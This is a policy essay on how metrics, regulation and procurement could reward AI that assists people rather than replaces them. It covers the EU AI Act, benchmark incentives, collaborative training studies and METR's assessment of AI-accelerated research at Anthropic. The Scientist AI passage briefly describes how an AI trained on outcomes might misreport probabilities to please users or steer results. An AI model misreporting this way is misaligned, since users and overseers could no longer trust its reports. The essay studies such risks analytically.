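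Manufacturers also learned what the tests covered. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side. Four years later, it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its "good" rating on the driver's side. Only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side that the test struck and neglected the other, so the institute introduced a passenger-side rating.

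A star rating for AI could combine the quality of finished work with the share of planted errors that users catch. It would need frequent new tasks for the same reason that the insurers needed a second crash test. It would also be harder to run than a crash-test rating, because people's skill with AI changes while a crash-test dummy behaves the same way every year, and because most AI models stay on sale for much less time than a new car. The insurers also had a financial interest in safer cars because they paid for crashes. No industry has a comparable interest in whether AI leaves workers more capable.

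### Duties under the law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that people can work effectively with AI. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Their designers must enable supervisors to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions along with the metric used to measure it.

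Neither article sets a numerical threshold, so a provider might install a stop button and list it as oversight even if supervisors rarely notice a problem in time to press it. European technical standards could close this gap by requiring a test in which, for instance, trained supervisors with a realistic workload must catch 90% of planted errors. The provider would pay for the test, and a system with poor explanations would fail.

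The act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment or improve work a person has already finished, unless they profile individuals. This rewards assistance in principle, but an employer or provider could claim the exemption by describing a system as preparatory even when staff approve whatever it recommends. Regulators could check how often staff disagree with the system and whether they are right when they do.

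These articles will apply later than planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives standards writers more time to add a human test, but it also means companies will go longer without one.

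California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety information, but neither requires them to measure how well their systems assist people. New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools. These audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but don't test whether it helps recruiters make better decisions. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software, so the missing audits don't prove that anyone broke the law.

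The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is weaker still. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes it as voluntary. Its reported commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None requires a company to measure how well people work with its systems, though an external auditor could verify such a figure if companies chose to publish one.

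Requiring companies to publish the trial behind any uplift figure they advertise is a narrower duty that might achieve more. American law already requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, when independent testing found 53%. Companies could avoid the duty by making only vague claims, but buyers would then have reason to ask why.

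### Who would resist, and who would push

Competition makes any burdensome requirement hard to sustain. A company that spends months on human trials may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind other countries. Grants, prizes and procurement are easier to defend because they don't require anyone to delay a release. Requirements that apply to every company selling in a large market also help, since no competitor there can skip them.

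The people who would gain from assistive AI are not an organised group. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, some managers prefer technology that makes workers easier to replace, because it gives managers more bargaining power over pay. Workers may resist tools that require new skills. Professionals also have reason to oppose tools that let less trained people do their work. The American Medical Association, for example, has long fought wider powers for nurse practitioners.

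Vague measures would make enforcement difficult even with support. In 111 of 741 cases in NIST's pilot, before the agency calibrated the judgments, annotators couldn't tell whether a chatbot had broken its rules, though the rules were as simple as not revealing a plot. "Meaningful human control" would be harder to judge, but evaluators can at least measure the share of errors caught and the minutes spent checking.

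US federal policy favours funding over mandates. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to put workers first and said AI should complement their work, which could justify grants and public trials. But Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, so a federal requirement to report uplift looks unlikely.

The table ranks the levers by a rough judgement of how soon someone could use each one and how much it would change developers' incentives, with equal weight on both. Procurement comes first because public bodies can start with their existing budgets and reward developers with contracts.

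| Rank | Lever | Who acts and pays | What they measure | Easiest way to evade it | Feasibility | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trials before procurement | Agencies, hospitals, schools | Staff time and errors with the new and old systems | Tune the product to the trial | Medium | High in health care and education |
| 2 | Public uplift trials | Government institutes | People alone, AI alone and the team | Train on similar tasks | High | Moderate |
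| 3 | Grants for shared trials | Foundations, research agencies | Uplift across several models | Withhold poor results | High | Moderate |
| 4 | Prizes | Foundations, research agencies | Team scores and later unaided work | Let people copy the AI | Medium | Moderate, may fade |
| 5 | Public star ratings | Consumer groups, insurers, governments | Finished work and errors caught | Improve only what the test covers | Low to medium | High if buyers use them |
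| 6 | Purchase commitments | Governments, large employers | A set gain in an independent trial | Shift work to another department | Low to medium | High if the sum is large |
| 7 | Human tests under the EU AI Act | Regulators and standards bodies act, providers pay | Errors supervisors catch in time | Describe the system as preparatory | Low before 2028 | Moderate |
| 8 | US duties to report uplift | Legislators act, developers pay | Results of uplift trials | Choose a flattering definition | Low | Low to moderate |

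## Whether a metric changes what AI can do or only how it is presented

A hospital that pays for uplift hopes developers will build systems that help nurses more. A developer might instead give its existing model a friendlier interface and advertise the result. The developer has little reason to build a different system if the work that raises a model's scores when it works alone already makes it better at helping people.

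### Effort follows the score

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, their 1991 paper on incentive pay. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend less time teaching creative thinking. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer does better by weakening the reward for the measured one.

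Haupt and colleagues put a benchmark designer in the employer's place and a laboratory in the worker's. For a benchmark with several items, the best weights are

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

This extends their formula for a single item. Here w lists what society gains from improvement on each item, Σ describes the noise in the scores, and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. M shows how much a unit of weight on one item improves that item and each of the others, so it includes spillovers.

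Suppose there are only two abilities, finishing tasks alone and helping people, and society values them equally. Putting one unit of weight on either ability improves that ability by one unit and changes the other by m. The scores have no noise.

| Spillover m | Change in helping if only solo work counts | Change in helping if only helping counts | Best weight on solo work if nobody can score helping |
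|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

When m is −0.5, the laboratory gets better at solo work but worse at helping, so the designer should halve the weight on the solo score. When m is 0.9, a solo benchmark already produces nine-tenths of the improvement in helping, and an assistive metric would change little. Much of the disagreement about assistive metrics is therefore about the value of m.

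Noise can also make a worthwhile metric a poor incentive. Suppose two items have no spillover between them and r is 1. A solo coding test has a social value of 1, responds readily to spending (x = 4) and has little noise (s = 1). Its best weight is 4 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A trial with people has twice the social value, but it is harder to improve (x = 1) and noisier (s = 4), so its best weight is only 0.4. If evaluators cut the trial's noise to 1, perhaps by having each participant use both systems, its best weight rises to 1.

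Haupt and colleagues also estimated the cheapest way to improve each item in OLMES, the collection of tests they audited. For half the items, it was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers. Pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14%, and those items typically cost 29 times as much to improve. An equal-weighted average therefore gives a laboratory an incentive to work on whatever fine-tuning can fix. The estimates come from a model with four billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, so the cost ratio could be very different for those systems.

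### Training for the team's result

The best evidence that a different metric can produce a different system comes from experiments that changed the training reward. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports an early one. It assumes that a person sees the AI's recommendation and confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. The experiment compared classifiers trained in the usual way with classifiers trained to maximise the expected value of the team's decisions, which counts correct answers, mistakes and the person's time.

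An invented example shows why making a classifier more accurate and making it more helpful to a person are different goals. A correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake −1. The person is right 90% of the time and spends time worth 0.1 on each case, so an unaided decision is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average. One classifier is right 85% of the time and equally confident about every case. Accepting its answers is also worth 0.7, so it adds nothing. A second classifier is right on 98% of an easy half of the cases and 60% of a hard half, or 79% overall, and its confidence shows which half a case belongs to. The person can accept its answers on the easy half, worth 0.96 per case, and solve the rest alone, which raises the average to 0.83.

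Bansal and colleagues found improvements of this kind on several real datasets, including some from high-stakes decisions. However, they modeled users with a formula, and the medical studies of human-AI teams showed that real people do not always accept an answer exactly when it is worth accepting.

*CollabLLM*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, applied the idea to conversation. Developers usually train a chatbot on how good its next reply looks. Suppose someone asks for help with an article, and the model can either write a draft or ask who will read it. A judge might give the draft 8 out of 10 and the question 3. But if, after four more exchanges, the draft leads to a final article that scores 6 and the question leads to one that scores 9, the usual training has rewarded the wrong reply.

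To avoid this, Wu and colleagues had a simulated user continue the conversation several turns beyond each candidate reply. They scored those continuations on the quality of the final result, how well the model interacted and how few tokens the conversation used. They then trained a small open model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer replies with better continuations. Across tasks in document writing, coding and mathematics, the trained model performed 18.5% better on average than the comparison systems, and language-model judges rated its interactivity 46.3% higher.

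The researchers also had 201 people write documents, each using one of the systems. With CollabLLM, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. These gains are much smaller than the judges' interactivity score suggested, and satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit. But the time saving came from real users, so the whole effect is harder to dismiss as a simulator quirk.

Later work extended the method to agents. *SWEET-RL*, also from 2025, trained a model to write programs and web pages with a simulated partner who knew what the finished work should look like. The model's success rate was six percentage points higher than with other methods for training on whole conversations. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, published later that year, rewarded agents for finishing the task, asking only essential questions and following the user's preferences. These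 agents outscored GPT-5 by an average of 21.6 points on the researchers' own measures, though the agents had been trained on those measures and GPT-5 had not.

In these experiments, researchers made the same starting model a better collaborator by changing the reward. The experiments show that developers can train for collaboration directly, at least in small models, but not that a published metric would persuade a laboratory to do so or that a much larger model would still benefit. The rewards also favour short conversations, so the trained systems might involve people only until it is clear what those people want.

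### One factor behind many scores

A new metric might change only how AI is presented, because existing scores already agree closely. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues ran many language models through a range of capability tests. A single weighted combination of the scores, chosen to best separate strong models from weak ones, accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between models. Several of the safety benchmarks they checked closely followed this combined score, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

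Calibration error, the gap between confidence and success rate, was only weakly related to general capability, but the Brier score, another measure of confidence, improved along with it. Rabanser and colleagues' predictability measure is one minus the Brier score, so a rise in it may partly reflect higher accuracy.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes direct use of this agreement. It gives each model one ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and predicts the model's score as

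1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If one number can predict a model's results on dozens of tests, a buyer may learn little from another test. This could easily be true of an uplift test, since stronger models generally give better advice.

But a correlation between scores isn't enough to determine m. A laboratory with more computing power, better data and more researchers can improve many abilities at once, so its scores would rise together even if training for one ability did nothing for the others. The common factor also comes almost entirely from tests of models working alone, so it can't establish that models that do well alone make good assistants. CentaurBench found only a modest correlation between how well models work alone and how well they assist, and the Princeton study found that reliability improved much less than accuracy.

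In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch also described a second, weaker pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well on tasks for agents and relatively badly on mathematics and images. This resembles Anthropic's commercial priorities, which is some evidence that what a laboratory chooses to work on affects what its models are good at, beyond their general progress.

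Before promoting a proposed assistive metric, evaluators can check whether it adds anything to a general index by scoring a range of models on both. If the correlation is 0.95, the index already explains about 90% of the variation in the metric, and some of the remainder is noise. If the correlation is 0.5, the index explains only 25%, but evaluators would need repeated trials to show that the remainder reflects stable differences between models.

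### From assistant to agent

A buyer can take the person out of a system sold as an assistant, even if its developer trained the model for collaboration. A scaffold can have the model take one step after another until the job is finished. Auto-GPT, an open-source scaffold released in March 2023, did this with GPT-4 about two weeks after the model came out.

A scaffold can't supply abilities the model lacks. Auto-GPT often repeated itself or lost track of its goal. Agents became much more useful after developers trained models on long tasks with tools, which suggests that what the models were trained to do mattered as well as the software around them.

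In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that developers would have strong reasons to train AI systems to act on their own, rather than build only tools that answer questions and leave the action to people. His economic argument is that a person slows the system down, so a company that removes the person can outcompete one that doesn't. This argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm, as in showing advertisements. It is weaker where avoiding a mistake matters far more than saving the person's time, or where the law requires a person to decide.

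His other argument, a technical one, is that a system can become more intelligent by learning to choose its own actions, such as which part of an image to examine, which data to learn from or how long to compute before answering, so a system that acts would outperform a tool even at answering questions. Language models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length fit his prediction well. But choosing which calculation to do next is much less dangerous than choosing whom to pay, and a laboratory can train a system to do the first without giving it the means to do the second.

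*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a design that departs from agents during training as well as in use. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates possible explanations for the data and estimates how probable each is. The other uses those explanations to answer questions:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

If a theory with a 70% probability gives an answer a 90% chance of being true, and the alternative, with a 30% probability, gives it a 20% chance, the system should report 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. Training rewards the system for getting such probabilities right, not for what happens after someone reads them. It would therefore have no reason to report 90% to please the user or bring about a result it preferred.

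This answers part of Gwern's objection, because the system can get better at explaining and predicting without learning to pursue goals. A user could still ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and pass the answer to a scaffold that acts on it. Bengio and colleagues recognise that danger, and suggest using the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's planned action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. The paper presents a research plan, so the design's performance against ordinary agents was still unknown. A benchmark that rewarded accurate probabilities would help such a system compete, but most current benchmarks reward finished work, which the system isn't meant to produce.

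### One person's automation, another's assistance

In *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb question whether developers should try to favour assistance at all, arguing that automating one person's task can assist someone else. London's taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which let many people who had never learned the streets drive passengers for a living.

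The result of an uplift trial of satellite navigation would depend on whom it recruited. Experienced taxi drivers might gain almost nothing, while newcomers would gain a great deal. Neither result would reflect that the taxi drivers' knowledge had become less valuable. A developer could recruit newcomers and truthfully report a large uplift, even though the product replaced a skill.

The objection is a good reason not to call a technology assistive just because some user benefits. Evaluators can partly answer it by naming the users in advance, reporting results separately for experts and novices, and repeating the test without the system. They would still need evidence about wages and employment to find out who gained overall. The objection is weaker when no person remains in the process, because the system then assists only the customers and owners.

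Automation and assistance also overlap in software research. An AI that writes the code for an experiment automates an engineer's task and assists the scientist who chose the experiment. If the experiment is meant to improve AI, this assistance may also speed the development of a system that can work without either person.

### Anthropic's research with AI assistants

METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

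METR based its estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This figure depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

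METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and made few contributions fully autonomously. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

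The employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were right, the company as a whole might not speed up as much. If just over half of all research work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the overall pace would only double.

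Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said they were the right choice. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free tokens, and notes disagreements within METR's team.

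The estimate could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on ordinary work, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could make progress faster still. METR found no major bottleneck likely to prevent progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

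### Does assistive use delay autonomy?

Some supporters of assistive AI hope it will give society more time before autonomous systems take over important work. The Anthropic study is evidence against a simple version of that hope. In the study, people kept directing the research and used AI mostly to help them, yet this probably made the models' scores rise faster, and those scores come largely from tests of models working alone.

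An assistive metric could still slow autonomy if it diverted enough effort. Suppose a laboratory moves a share d of its research from autonomous systems to better assistants, and those assistants make all its researchers a times as productive. Work on autonomy then proceeds at (1 − d)a times its previous pace, so it slows only if

d > 1 − 1/a

If the new assistants make researchers 10% more productive, diverting more than about 9% of the effort to building them slows work on autonomy. If they double productivity, the laboratory would have to divert more than half to slow that work. The formula assumes that work on assistants contributes nothing directly to autonomy. In practice it probably contributes something, because developers learn from people's corrections what their systems can't yet do alone.

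The effect also depends on who receives the help. A better assistant for people who train AI models directly speeds up AI research, while one for nurses might do so indirectly, by bringing in revenue that pays for more research. Governments and funders could therefore reward uplift in nursing or teaching while treating uplift in AI research as a warning, as evaluators already do when a model helps people design biological weapons.

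Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this second kind. The company reaches it if AI doubles, or is likely to double, the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the old rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its observations of current ones.

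The threshold for dangerous acceleration doesn't require AI to work alone. Anthropic's policy has a separate test for a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, and the company said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that. Acceleration could therefore reach the threshold while people still make the decisions. The filing also warned that the company might lose sight of some of its own processes as Claude does more of the work, so people could still make the decisions but understand them less.

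On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal limits on using AI to improve AI. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), one proposed rule would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

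As InfoCom describes it, the wait covers a new model's use in that research generally, so a laboratory couldn't avoid it by calling the model an assistant. The wait's effect would depend on how often the laboratory finishes a new model. If it finished one every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of that research for about 12% of the time before its successor was ready, and a 90-day wait would keep it out for 75%. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.
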